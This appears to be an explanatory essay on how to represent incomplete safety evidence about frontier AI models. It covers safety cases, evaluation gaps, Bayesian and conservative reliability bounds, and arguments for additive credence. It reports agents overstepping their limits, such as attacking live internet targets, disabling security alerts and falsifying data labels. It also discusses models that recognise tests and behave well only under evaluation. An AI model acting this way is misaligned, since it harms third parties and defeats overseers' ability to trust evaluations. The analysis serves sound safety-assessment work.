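# How to represent incomplete evidence about a model's safety: additive probability and its alternatives

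## What evaluations of a frontier model leave unknown

Developers test an AI model before they release it, but no set of tests covers every condition the model will be used in. Whoever judges its safety therefore has good results for some conditions and no results for others. Additive probability, the usual way to express confidence given such evidence, assigns one number to the claim that the model is safe and the remaining probability to the claim that it is not. Other methods use a range of numbers, measure the support for a claim separately from the support for its denial, or rank a claim by the reasons for doubt that have been ruled out.

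### Frontier models, evaluations and safety cases

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A single model can write a letter, debug a program and answer a medical question. Many frontier models also work as agents, using tools such as a web browser or a command line to carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. This breadth makes testing hard, because nobody can list in advance everything users will ask for.

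An evaluation is a planned test of what a model can do or tends to do. A model may be able to delete a company's records yet never do so unasked, so a test of the ability gives little evidence about the tendency. Some evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. In others, called red-teaming, people or programs search for ways to make the model misbehave and adapt the search as they go.

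Drawing a conclusion about safety from a test result requires an argument. A safety case is a structured, written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The nuclear power and aviation industries used safety cases long before AI developers took an interest in them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which they hold. Its illustrative objective is a chance below 1 in 10 million per year that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths. The paper also starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe unless the developer argues convincingly otherwise. This assumption puts the burden of proof on the developer and is not an estimate that the system is probably dangerous.

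In its published safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind argues that the model cannot cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. According to the company, such harm requires both great skill at concealment and an awareness of the model's own situation, and tests on stand-in tasks indicate that the model does not have both. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) sets out the objections of six outside reviewers who spent about three months on the argument. One objection is to the premise that severe harm requires concealment. In July 2024 a single faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines without anyone hiding anything. More runs of the same tests would not answer this objection, because it concerns the inference from the test results to the conclusion.

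### Why the evidence is incomplete

Evaluations cover few of the conditions that matter, and even a small untested change in wording can get past a model's safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped guide, describes how researchers got past a model's safety training by putting harmful requests into the past tense. OpenAI wrote in December 2026 that it wants to know how models behave "across far more situations than we can ever test", as quoted in *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ*, a news report by the Ukrainian outlet РБК-Украина.

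It is also far easier to show by testing that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, make this asymmetry central to their case against relying heavily on evaluations. If a model completes a task, it can do at least that much. If it fails, the ability may be missing, or the evaluators may not have found the way to bring it out, and they have no principled method for telling which. Barnett and Thiergart's best evidence comes from a computer security benchmark. In the original test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the memory flaws of one common type. Another team then gave the same model better scaffolding, the software that supplies a model with tools and organises its steps. With it, the model exploited 71% of the flaws at the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts.

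Barnett and Thiergart accepted that evaluations might settle some questions about misuse, because evaluators need only be better than the likely attackers at bringing out dangerous abilities. That is difficult but possible in principle. It is not enough for a model that acts on its own, which might use abilities that no evaluator has found. On tendencies, they held that an evaluator can catch a model misbehaving by setting a trap, but that passing such a test is not robust evidence that the model will behave well elsewhere. Evaluators also cannot test for dangers that nobody has thought of.

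That was in 2024, and models have changed a great deal since, but the main point has held up. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" between results before release and behaviour in the world, and warns that a red team's failure to find risks does not imply that the risks are low. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which came out of a meeting of researchers, developers and officials in May 2026, says that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour, and that the worst behaviour found is typically only a lower bound on the worst possible. Its example is OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose evaluations in April 2025 missed a degree of flattery that led the model to affirm unhealthy behaviour in some users. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) adds that evaluators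 may give a model less computing time, fewer attempts or weaker tools than later users will. It cites Barnett and Thiergart for this, so its agreement with them is not wholly independent.

A test that finds no harmful answers is strong evidence against common failures and weak evidence against rare ones. The sample size determines how rare a failure can be before the evidence becomes weak. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far such a result should move someone who is undecided between two rates of harm, one half the other. With a benchmark of 520 prompts, a clean result multiplies the odds in favour of the lower rate by nearly 14 if the rates are 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, but by only 1.3 if they are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000.

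Kaur's view and Barnett and Thiergart's can both be right, because they concern different claims. A run of failures cannot establish an upper bound on what a model could do with the best tools and the most skilful prompting. But how often the model does something, on tasks of a fixed kind in a fixed set-up, is an ordinary rate, and a sample can limit a rate from above. Barnett and Thiergart accept that results on a standard set of tasks support statistical predictions about further tasks from the same set. The difficulty is with tasks from outside the set. Kaur makes the same reservation, saying that an inference from tests to deployment needs a large enough sample, test inputs that represent what the model will meet, and success that generalises beyond the particular items. Running the same tests more times meets only the first of these conditions. For similar reasons AISI, the British government's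 AI Security Institute, has argued that an unsuccessful search for faults should be trusted only if there are also positive reasons to think the search was reliable, such as a capable red team with a strong incentive to succeed.

Tests can make a model look either safer or less safe than it is in deployment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which researchers trained language models to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found the reverse at OpenAI, where all six models they compared did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA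 detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the test measured whether models respect warnings, and the gap ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. These results are hard to interpret because the test cases only approximately matched the real ones, and because models can recognise a test and guess at its purpose. Even so, they show that a poor match between test and deployment is not in itself a sign of hidden danger.

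*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states that benchmarks may leave out the tools, users and permissions that determine a model's behaviour elsewhere, and that these gaps create uncertainty but do not prove that a dangerous hidden capability exists. It is hard to represent this uncertainty without implying that such a capability exists.

### Credence, randomness and ignorance

A credence is how strongly someone believes a claim, on a scale from 0 to 1. Zero stands for certainty that the claim is false and 1 for certainty that it is true. On the standard view credences are additive. If two claims exclude each other, the credence that one or the other is true equals the sum of the credences in each:

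P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).

In additive probability, the credences in a claim and its denial must sum to 1, because exactly one of them is true. Someone with credence 0.8 that a model is safe enough must therefore have credence 0.2 that it is not. They cannot leave any credence unassigned to represent a lack of evidence either way.

Suppose someone is about to take a bulb from a box of old light bulbs and see whether it lights. The landlord has tried every bulb, found that exactly half work, and shaken the box. The only thing the landlord doesn't know is which bulb comes next. This uncertainty comes from randomness, and a credence of 0.5 that the bulb will light describes it well. A new tenant, who has no idea how old the bulbs are or whether anyone has kept the dead ones, is uncertain out of ignorance. Pressed for a number, the tenant may also say 0.5, because nothing favours either answer.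 If the box had instead stood in a flooded cellar, and the tenant had tried thirty bulbs without getting a light, the tenant would have good reason to think the next one will fail too, and a credence near 0 would express disbelief.

The landlord and the tenant with the unexamined box both give a probability of 0.5, but for different reasons. Suppose each of them draws a bulb, tests it, puts it back and shakes the box, ten times over, and the bulb lights on nine of the ten draws. The landlord still gives 0.5 for the next draw, while the tenant has learned a good deal and should raise the estimate. Before the trial, it would have made sense for the tenant, but not the landlord, to pay to test a few bulbs. John Maynard Keynes used the term "weight of evidence" for the amount of relevant evidence, regardless of which conclusion it supports, and the tenant's initial 0.5 has almost no evidence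 behind it.

The tenant's answer is odd in a second way, because it gives the other half of the scale to "it will fail", although the tenant has no more evidence of failure than of success. This makes an ignorant tenant look like someone who half disbelieves the claim. That is harmless with light bulbs, but it may matter more when the claim is that a model will not destroy something and the missing evidence concerns conditions that nobody has tested.

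### The example model

Methods are easier to compare using one set of facts simple enough to calculate with. The model described here and its numbers are invented.

The example model is an agent that works on its users' computer systems. The failure considered here is a destructive unauthorised action, in which the model deletes files, wipes a database or shuts down a service without permission. The model is fictional, but real agents have taken unauthorised actions. In July 2026 AISI discovered that agents in one of its security tests had acted against real people and organisations on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. Infobae reports a milder case at OpenAI, in which a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack. The agent took the order to include monitoring notifications and switched off security alerts.

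Suppose that ten kinds of condition might lead the example model to such an action, and that every task in deployment falls under exactly one of them. Evaluators tested six of the ten. They ran the model 500 times under each, on tasks like those it will meet in use, and saw no failure. The calculations to come pool these runs as one sample of 3,000, which presumes that the runs are independent of one another and that their mix resembles the mix of such tasks in deployment. The evaluators did not test the other four kinds:

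- very long tasks
- tasks where the model thinks nobody is watching
- work alongside other agents
- work with unfamiliar tools

Together these four make up 10% of the tasks in deployment. Each is a defeater, a specific reason to doubt that the model is safe, and nobody has confirmed or removed it.

Real evaluators have no complete list of the conditions that could cause trouble, and they seldom know what share of future use each condition will make up. The example leaves out these difficulties to isolate the remaining one.

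Two claims are at stake. The narrow claim is that the model fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks of the kinds that were tested. The full claim is that it fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks across the whole deployment, untested kinds included. Write *a* for the failure rate on the tested kinds and *b* for the average failure rate on the untested ones. The narrow claim is then

*a* < 0.001,

and the full claim is

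0.9*a* + 0.1*b* < 0.001.

Neither claim implies the other. If the model never fails on the tested kinds of task, the narrow claim is true, but by the second inequality the full claim is true only when *b* is below 0.01, or 1 failure in 100 tasks. If *b* were 0.02, the overall rate would be 0.002, twice the limit. Conversely, if *a* were slightly above the limit, at 0.00105, and *b* were zero, the narrow claim would be false and the full claim true.

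The 3,000 runs are direct evidence about *a*. They are evidence about *b* only if the model's behaviour under the tested conditions is some guide to its behaviour under the untested ones, and we can't tell from the description whether it is. What should someone who knows only this say about the narrow claim and the full one?

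## What additive probability says after a clean run of tests

Additive probability gives the narrow claim a probability of about 95%. It can give the full claim anything from 95% to nearly zero, depending on what the assessor assumes about the four untested kinds of task.

### The narrow claim

Bayes's rule is the standard method for revising a credence in the light of evidence. For a claim H and evidence E,

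P(H given E) = P(H) × P(E given H) / P(E).

P(H) is the prior, the probability of the claim before the evidence. P(E given H) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and P(E) is the probability of seeing it whether or not the claim is true. The result is the posterior, the probability of the claim given the evidence. A claim becomes more probable when the evidence is more likely if the claim is true than if it is false.

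The failure rate *a* is unknown and could be any number from 0 to 1, so the assessor needs a prior over that range. The simplest choice is the uniform prior, which spreads probability evenly. On this prior, *a* is as likely to lie between 0.2 and 0.3 as between 0.7 and 0.8.

If the failure rate is *a*, one run is clean with probability 1 − *a*, and 3,000 independent runs are all clean with probability (1 − *a*)³⁰⁰⁰. Multiplying the uniform prior by this quantity gives a curve that is highest at zero and falls steeply. The area under the curve is 1/3,001, and dividing by that area makes the total probability 1 again. The probability that *a* lies below some limit *t* is then

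P(*a* < *t*) = 1 − (1 − *t*)³⁰⁰¹.

For *t* = 0.001 the last term is 0.0497, so the narrow claim has a probability of 95.0%, up from 0.1% under the uniform prior. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) gives a matching figure for a longer test: 4,602 clean runs support the same limit with 99% confidence, provided that the test cases represent real use and the evaluators recognise every failure.

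The same method works when some runs fail. The uniform prior is Beta(1, 1), one of a family of curves called beta distributions, each of which has two parameters. To update a beta distribution, the assessor adds the number of failures to the first parameter and the number of clean runs to the second, which statisticians call a beta-binomial calculation. The clean test therefore yields Beta(1, 3001). A single failure among the 3,000 runs would have yielded Beta(2, 3000) and lowered the probability of the narrow claim to 80%.

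After *n* test runs with no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/*n*, a shortcut called the rule of three. The limit is the failure rate *p* at which *n* clean runs would have a 1-in-20 chance of occurring, so it solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, the solution is close to 3/*n*. For 3,000 clean runs, the limit is about 0.001.

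The rule of three and the Bayesian calculation give matching numbers, but the numbers mean different things. The rule describes the test, which a model that fails once in 1,000 tasks would have only a 5% chance of passing. The assessor needs a prior to say how probable it is that this particular model fails less often than that. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, a 2019 paper on how many miles a self-driving car must cover, says the two notions of confidence have radically different meanings and notes that people make decisions using either one.

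### How much the prior matters

The uniform prior implies an expected failure rate of 50%, so it is less neutral than it may look. Statisticians often prefer Jeffreys's prior, Beta(½, ½), which gives the same answers whether one writes the unknown as a rate or as odds. It puts more weight near 0 and near 1 than the uniform prior does, so the probability of the narrow claim starts at 2% instead of 0.1%. After the 3,000 runs, it rises to about 98.6%.

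The two priors give broadly similar results, though a regulator might care whether the chance that the narrow claim is false is 5% or 1.4%. Priors based on real information can change the result more. Suppose the evaluators had seen an earlier version of the example model fail in 2 of 1,000 similar tasks, and counted those tasks as if the new version had performed them. Starting from the uniform prior, they would then give the narrow claim a probability of 76%. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) takes the strict view that test results support a reliability claim only for the version of the software that produced them. An evaluator who accepts this view would exclude the earlier tasks and return to 95%, but one who thinks that a model's faults tend to survive retraining would not.

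The choice of prior also affects predictions. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) state in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* that after *n* hours without failure, and with no other information, the best estimate of the chance of another *n* clean hours is about 50%. The uniform prior agrees with this for the example model, giving a chance of 3,001/6,001 that the next 3,000 tasks of the tested kinds are also clean. Jeffreys's prior gives 71%, and having no other information does not settle which prior to use.

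When the data contain many failures, reasonable priors soon lead to similar conclusions. But safety tests of a good model produce few failures or none. According to the 2019 paper on road testing, conclusions are then seriously sensitive to the assumed prior, and filling in its details without grounds risks "dangerously unsound reasoning".

The result also depends on the runs being independent. If the 3,000 runs were really 300 different tasks, each repeated ten times with the same outcome, they would provide only as much evidence as 300 runs, and the uniform prior would give the narrow claim a probability of only 26%.

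### The full claim

For the full claim, 0.9*a* + 0.1*b* < 0.001, the assessor also needs an assumption about *b*, the failure rate on the untested kinds of task.

One assumption is that the model behaves the same way on untested tasks as on tested ones. Then *b* equals *a*, so the two claims are the same and the answer stays at 95%.

Another is that the two rates are independent and *b* has its own uniform prior. Rearranging the inequality shows that the full claim is true when *b* is below 0.01 − 9*a*. After the clean runs the average value of *a* is about 0.00033, so on average *b* must be below about 0.007. A uniform prior puts a 0.7% probability on that, and the exact calculation gives 0.71%. More runs on the tested kinds would hardly help, because even if the evaluators proved that *a* is zero, *b* would still have to be below 0.01, which has a probability of only 1%.

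Neither assumption is very believable. A model that has never destroyed anything in 3,000 tasks is unlikely to do so in half of all tasks with unfamiliar tools, which is what a uniform prior on *b* leads one to expect. But behaviour can differ between conditions, and the assessor may well want something in between. Let *w* be the credence that untested tasks behave exactly like tested ones, with the remaining 1 − *w* on the independent uniform prior. The probability of the full claim is then

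0.95*w* + 0.007(1 − *w*).

With *w* at one half, this comes to 48%. To reach 90%, *w* must be about 0.95. The 3,000 runs cannot change *w*, the assessor's credence in the resemblance, because both assumptions made the same predictions about the tested kinds of task. The answer therefore depends largely on the credence the assessor had before the tests.

| Assumption about the untested tasks | Probability of the full claim |
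|---|---|
| They behave exactly like the tested ones | 95% |
| Even odds between exact likeness and an independent uniform prior | 48% |
| Independent of the tested ones, with Jeffreys's prior for both rates | 6% |
| Independent of the tested ones, with a uniform prior for both rates | 0.7% |
| Four equally common kinds, each with its own independent uniform prior | less than 1 in 9 million |

In the last row, the assessor still professes ignorance, but about four separate rates instead of their average. Four rates with independent uniform priors are very unlikely all to be small, so their average is very unlikely to be below 0.01.

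A change in test conditions can greatly change the rate of bad behavior. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test by Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, in which the model had to label data for simulated research into the welfare of AI models. When the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would do, the model produced no false labels in 20,000 runs, which by the rule of three puts the rate below about 1 in 6,700. Without the explanation, it falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, more than ten times that limit. An evaluator who had tried only the first prompt would have estimated *a* very well but been badly wrong about *b*.

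New evidence helps most where there was none before. Suppose the evaluators of the example model can do 500 more runs, and all of them are clean. If they use these runs on the six kinds of task they have already tested, the probability of the full claim under the independent uniform prior rises from 0.71% to 0.75%. If they spread the runs over the four untested kinds, in proportion to use, it rises to about 91%.

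### Tests that an unsafe model would also pass

So far the calculation has assumed that the model behaves in tests as it does in use. A simpler example shows what happens when that assumption weakens. Suppose a model is either safe or unsafe, the assessor's prior is 0.5 for each, and a safe model always passes a certain test. If an unsafe model passes 10% of the time, a pass raises the probability that the model is safe to

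0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.91.

If an unsafe model passes 90% of the time, the same formula gives 0.53, so the same test result is now almost no evidence that the model is safe.

The posterior odds that the model is safe equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the model is safe divided by its probability if the model is unsafe. This ratio is 10 in the first case and about 1.1 in the second. The factors Kaur calculated for a clean benchmark of 520 prompts are also likelihood ratios.

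Repeating a test helps if unsafe models pass by luck. Ten independent passes on the test that an unsafe model passes 90% of the time would raise the probability of safety from 0.5 to 0.74. Repetition does not help if unsafe models recognise the test and behave well for its duration, since a model that can do so once may do so every time. If one unsafe model in five could always do this, no number of passes would raise the probability of safety above about 0.83.

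Models often recognise tests. In October 2025, Nolan's *‘I think you’re testing me’* reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often understood that it was being tested. Rates at OpenAI have since risen. The company replayed more than 54,000 of its staff's coding tasks to predict how GPT-6 Astra would behave, and the model's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo found such awareness in 41.1% of its samples with the model set to reason at length, and in 50.6% at the maximum setting. It concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it had seen were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. The blogger thezvi quotes this finding in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*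 and infers that we should assume future Astra models always know when they are being tested, unless OpenAI changes course.

That inference goes beyond the figures, because none of them is the probability that an unsafe model would pass. That probability also depends on whether a model acts differently once it recognises a test, and on how often it recognises one without writing that down. One OpenAI result bears on the first point. In the replayed tasks, GPT-6 Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. The reduction was about 57% when OpenAI excluded every case in which either model said it suspected a test. Voiced suspicion therefore does not explain the improvement, though suspicion that the models did not voice might.

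Awareness of a test can also make bad behaviour hard to interpret. AISI put GPT-6 Astra into simulated security exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. The model attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled out using it. The model often considered that the setting might be a simulation, and AISI could not yet tell how much this affected its behaviour. If a safe model sometimes misbehaves because it thinks nothing is real, a failed test is weaker evidence that a model is unsafe, just as awareness of a test makes a pass weaker evidence that it is safe.

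For the example model, even a slight suspicion of this kind can overturn the result. Suppose the assessor starts with a 1% credence that the model recognises every test and never misbehaves in one, whatever it does in real use. Such a model was certain to produce 3,000 clean runs, while an ordinary model had only a 1 in 3,001 chance of doing so under the uniform prior. Bayes's rule therefore raises the suspicion from 1% to about 97%, and the narrow claim, now taken to be about real use, drops from 95% to 3%. With Jeffreys's prior, which gives clean runs a higher probability, it drops only to about 51%. An assessor who had expected near-perfect behaviour would barely change their view, because they already expected the tests to be clean.

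### Conservative Bayesian inference

When the answer depends heavily on the prior, one remedy is to state only the part of the prior one can defend and assume the worst about the rest. Engineers who assess safety-critical software call this conservative Bayesian inference.

The idea grew out of a habit in real safety cases. When British regulators licensed the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in the early 1990s, its software-based protection system was supposed to fail on no more than 1 demand in 10,000. Experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure. A review of the whole plant then showed that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, and the regulators accepted that. Bishop and colleagues recall that some of the reasoning seemed to be that anyone reasonably confident of 1 in 10,000 could treat 1 in 1,000 as true. They set out to find when this step is justified.

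Suppose an assessor will say only that the failure rate is below *y*, with doubt *x*. The most pessimistic prior that fits this statement puts probability 1 − *x* on a rate of exactly *y* and probability *x* on a rate of 1, a system that always fails. The chance of failure on the next task is then at most

*y*(1 − *x*) + *x* = *x* + *y* − *xy*.

This bound is harsh because it includes the full doubt, *x*. For the chance of failure to be at most 1 in 1,000 when *y* is 1 in 10,000, *x* must be no more than about 0.0009, so the assessor needs 99.91% confidence in the stronger claim.

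Clean runs lower the bound quickly, since a system that always fails cannot produce even one. Bishop and colleagues consider an assessor who is 99% confident that the failure rate is below 0.0005. The bound is 0.0105 before any testing and 0.00057 after only 50 clean runs. For the example model, if an assessor starts out 90% confident that *a* is below 1 in 10,000, the bound falls from about 1 in 10 to about 1 in 8,800 after the 3,000 runs. If the assessor starts out only 50% confident, the bound still falls to about 1 in 5,200.

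With this method, an assessor can get a usable number from one modest statement of belief, without inventing the rest of a prior. The number can go directly into a larger safety case, and whoever uses it there knows that it errs on the side of caution.

But the bound cannot fall below *y*, however long the system runs without failure, unless the assessor says something about how the rate might be distributed below *y*. Bishop and colleagues remove this limit by letting the assessor give some probability to the system having no faults at all. They think an expert might do this for simple software with formal proofs of its correctness, but it is hard to see how anyone could do it for a frontier model.

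The caution also depends on the question being asked. Suppose the assessor's only prior statement is 90% confidence that *a* is below 1 in 1,000. After the 3,000 runs, the chance of failure on the next task is at most about 1 in 990, down from about 1 in 10. For confidence that *a* is below 1 in 1,000, however, the worst prior puts all the probability just below and just above that rate. The runs cannot distinguish two rates so close together, so the guaranteed confidence stays at 90%. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) addresses this second kind of question, looking for the prior that gives the least confidence in a required limit.

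Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, draw the general conclusion that this sort of conservatism is relative, not absolute. They solve the problem for a longer future. Given *k* clean runs, they find the smallest value that

E[(1 − *a*)ᵐ⁺ᵏ] / E[(1 − *a*)ᵏ]

can take over every prior that fits the assessor's statements, where E stands for an average over the prior. This is the worst-case chance that the next *m* tasks are clean as well. For the assessor who began with 90% confidence in 1 in 10,000, the chance that another 3,000 tasks of the tested kinds are clean is at least 72%. The uniform prior gave only 50%. A "conservative" answer can thus be more optimistic than an ordinary one if the beliefs that go into it are stronger.

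Aviation depends on such beliefs. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that demonstrating a critical failure rate of one in a billion hours by testing alone would take about 115,000 years. If the assessors are already 95% confident that the software has no critical faults, *n* clean hours make another 10*n* clean hours likely, and the chance is still about 96% on the worst prior consistent with that confidence. In Bloomfield and Rushby's account, the 95% confidence comes from a nearly complete understanding of how the system works, what its hazards are and how the design deals with them. Developers of frontier models do not have that kind of understanding of their models.

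The method also assumes, as the ordinary calculation does, that the tests represent real use, that the evaluators catch every failure, and that the runs are independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) relaxes the independence assumption by extending the method to tests whose outcomes may be linked. According to Salako and Muhammad, later work of this kind shows that even small departures from independence can matter a good deal.

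The assumption that testing is representative fails for the example model's full deployment. On the tested 90% of tasks, the assessor who began with 90% confidence has a bound of about 1 in 8,800 on the chance of failure. On the other 10% there are no clean runs, so the much higher original bound still applies. To keep the chance of failure on the next task, whichever group it comes from, at or below 1 in 1,000, the assessor would need to be about 99.2% confident, before running any of the untested tasks, that the model fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 of them.

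## Arguments for and against additive credence

Someone assessing the example model might want to leave some credence unassigned. Suppose an assessor accepts the 95% for the narrow claim but is only 60% confident that the clean results carry over to the untested kinds of task. Multiplying the two figures, the assessor gives the full claim a credence of 0.57. Having seen no sign of failure, the assessor gives the claim's denial 0 and leaves the other 0.43 unassigned. Additive probability requires the credences in a claim and its denial to sum to 1, and its defenders have tried to prove that rationality requires this.

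### The Dutch book argument

The oldest proof that credences should be additive starts from betting. Frank Ramsey in 1926 and Bruno de Finetti in 1937 both held that the bets a person would accept show their credences. If a ticket pays $1 when a claim is true and nothing when it is false, someone with credence 0.57 in the claim should regard 57 cents as the fair price, meaning that they would as readily sell the ticket for that amount as buy it. A Dutch book is a set of bets that a person regards as individually fair but that together guarantee the person a loss.

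A bookmaker can guarantee the assessor a loss by buying a ticket on the full claim for 57 cents and a ticket on its denial for nothing.

| | Ticket on the full claim, sold for $0.57 | Ticket on its denial, sold for $0 | Assessor's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full claim true | −$0.43 | $0 | −$0.43 |
| Full claim false | +$0.57 | −$1.00 | −$0.43 |

Exactly one of the tickets must pay out, so the pair is worth $1, and the assessor has sold it for 57 cents. In general, if the prices are *p* and *q*, selling the pair brings in *p* + *q* − 1 whichever ticket pays out, and buying it brings in 1 − *p* − *q*. One of these is a sure loss unless *p* + *q* = 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* describes similar bets for the other rules of probability. It also gives the converse, which Lehman and Kemeny proved independently in 1955, that no set of bets of this kind guarantees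 a loss to someone whose credences obey the rules.

The assessor could refuse to bet, or might meet a generous bookmaker who reverses the trades and gives them a sure gain, which the philosopher Alan Hájek calls a Czech book. So the problem with non-additive credences cannot be that they lose the assessor money. Ramsey gave a better explanation when he said that such a person's choices would depend on the form in which the options were offered. The assessor values a dollar in cash at a dollar, but values two tickets that together guarantee a dollar at only 57 cents.

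That is a serious charge, but it holds only if the assessor would buy and sell a ticket at the same price. Hájek states this assumption when he defines a Dutch book, and says he will relax it later. An assessor who gives the denial 0 for lack of evidence would pay nothing for a ticket on it, but would be foolish to give one away. If 57 cents and zero are only the assessor's maximum buying prices, the bookmaker can trade both tickets only by selling them to the assessor, who then gains 43 cents.

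The proof also works only if people who would accept two bets separately would accept them together. The encyclopedia's counterexample is a person with $4 who needs $2 for the bus home. They might accept either of two $2 bets but not both, because if they lost both they would have to walk.

John Norton argues in *Why Not Bayes* that requiring a single price for a bet already turns belief into a single number, and that the rest of the proof only draws out the consequences. He thinks the requirement is reasonable in casinos and insurance markets, where people do have to name prices, but has no basis elsewhere. A decision to release a model falls somewhere in between. The developer has to decide, because holding the model back is also a choice and has its own drawbacks. But it can choose without being willing to take either side of a bet at one price.

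### The accuracy argument

Some philosophers objected that losing money has no bearing on whether a belief is well founded. Joyce (1998), in *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*, answered them with an argument based on accuracy instead of money. He treats a credence as an estimate of a truth value, which is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. A credence is more accurate the closer it is to that value.

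One way to measure inaccuracy is to square each error and add up the squares. If the full claim is true, the assessor's credences of 0.57 and 0 miss by 0.43 and 0, for a total of 0.185. If it is false, they miss by 0.57 and 1, for a total of 1.325. Now split the unassigned 0.43 equally between the claim and its denial:

| Credences in the full claim and its denial | Inaccuracy if the claim is true | Inaccuracy if it is false |
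|---|---|---|
| 0.57 and 0 | 0.185 | 1.325 |
| 0.785 and 0.215 | 0.092 | 1.232 |

The additive pair is more accurate in both cases, as is any other additive pair that gives the claim a credence between about 0.70 and 0.81. The assessor can therefore know, without learning anything more about the model, that other credences would be closer to the truth. Joyce proves that the same holds for every non-additive set of credences if the measure of inaccuracy meets six conditions. One of them is that moving a single credence closer to the truth always reduces inaccuracy.

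Maher, in *Joyce's Argument for Probabilism*, argues that two of the proof's six conditions are implausible and that the proof fails without them. In *Circularity in the Scoring Rule Vindication of Probabilities*, Norton shows that the proof also fails if the errors are raised to the power 2.01 or 1.99 instead of squared. Any exponent above 1 still favours additive credences for a claim and its denial alone, but this does not hold for three or more possibilities. If one cubes the errors, for example, a credence of 0.41 in each of three exclusive possibilities is more accurate than one third in each, whichever of the three is true.

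Defenders now rely on a simpler condition, called strict propriety. A measure of accuracy is strictly proper if anyone with additive credences expects their own credences to be more accurate than any others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) gives a theorem that holds for any continuous measure that meets this condition. Plain absolute error does not meet it, because someone with credence 0.6 in a claim would expect to reduce their error by exaggerating their credence to 1.

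Norton complains that strict propriety builds in a preference for probabilities. Joyce's later defence is that any additive credence could be the one right response to some body of evidence, so a good accuracy measure should not push people away from that credence. This seems right for a coin with a known bias, for example, and it makes the choice of measure much less arbitrary than Norton suggests.

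A weaker point in the proof is its premise that the numbers are estimates of truth. The assessor gave the denial 0 because nothing supported it, not as an estimate that it is false. Every pair of credences that beats 0.57 and 0 under squared error also raises the credence in the full claim above 0.57, without any new evidence. Easwaran and Fitelson raised a similar objection in 2012, arguing that a more accurate set of credences may fit the evidence less well. Joyce and Pettigrew have both replied to it.

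Joyce himself calls exact numerical credence a "useful fiction". He represents realistic opinions by a set of credence functions and requires only that at least one of them be additive. An assessor whose lowest values for a claim and its negation are 0.57 and 0 meets this requirement, because the set can include a function that assigns them 0.57 and 0.43.

Accuracy does not clearly favour ranges either. Schoenfield proved in 2017 that, under a few general conditions, every range has a single additive credence function that is exactly as accurate however things turn out, so no one would ever need a range for the sake of accuracy. According to the encyclopedia, Konek replies that the right measure of accuracy also depends on a person's attitude to the risk of error, so different measures can favour different ranges.

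### Cox's theorem

The physicist Richard Cox used neither bets nor errors. He asked what rules any numerical measure of support must follow if it is to behave sensibly. Write (A given C) for the support that evidence C gives to claim A. As Norton sets them out, Cox's main premises are:

- Support is a real number.
- The support for A determines the support for its denial.
- The support for "A and B" given C depends only on the support for B given C and the support for A given B and C together.

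From these assumptions and some smoothness conditions, Cox derived that the numbers can always be rescaled to multiply and add as probabilities do. Choosing a different scale, such as odds, therefore makes no real difference.

The assessor will reject the second premise. A colleague might also give the full claim 0.57 but, having seen an earlier model fail on unfamiliar tools, give its denial 0.43. The two agree about the claim but not about its denial, so the first number cannot determine the second. E. T. Jaynes, who developed Cox's approach, wrote that the plausibility of a denial must depend in some way on that of the claim. Someone who separates ignorance from disbelief rejects this dependence. Jaynes also argued that support must be a real number because a reasoning robot's brain has to work by a definite physical process. Norton answers that computers can handle many other kinds of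 quantity and structure, and a pair of numbers would be enough here.

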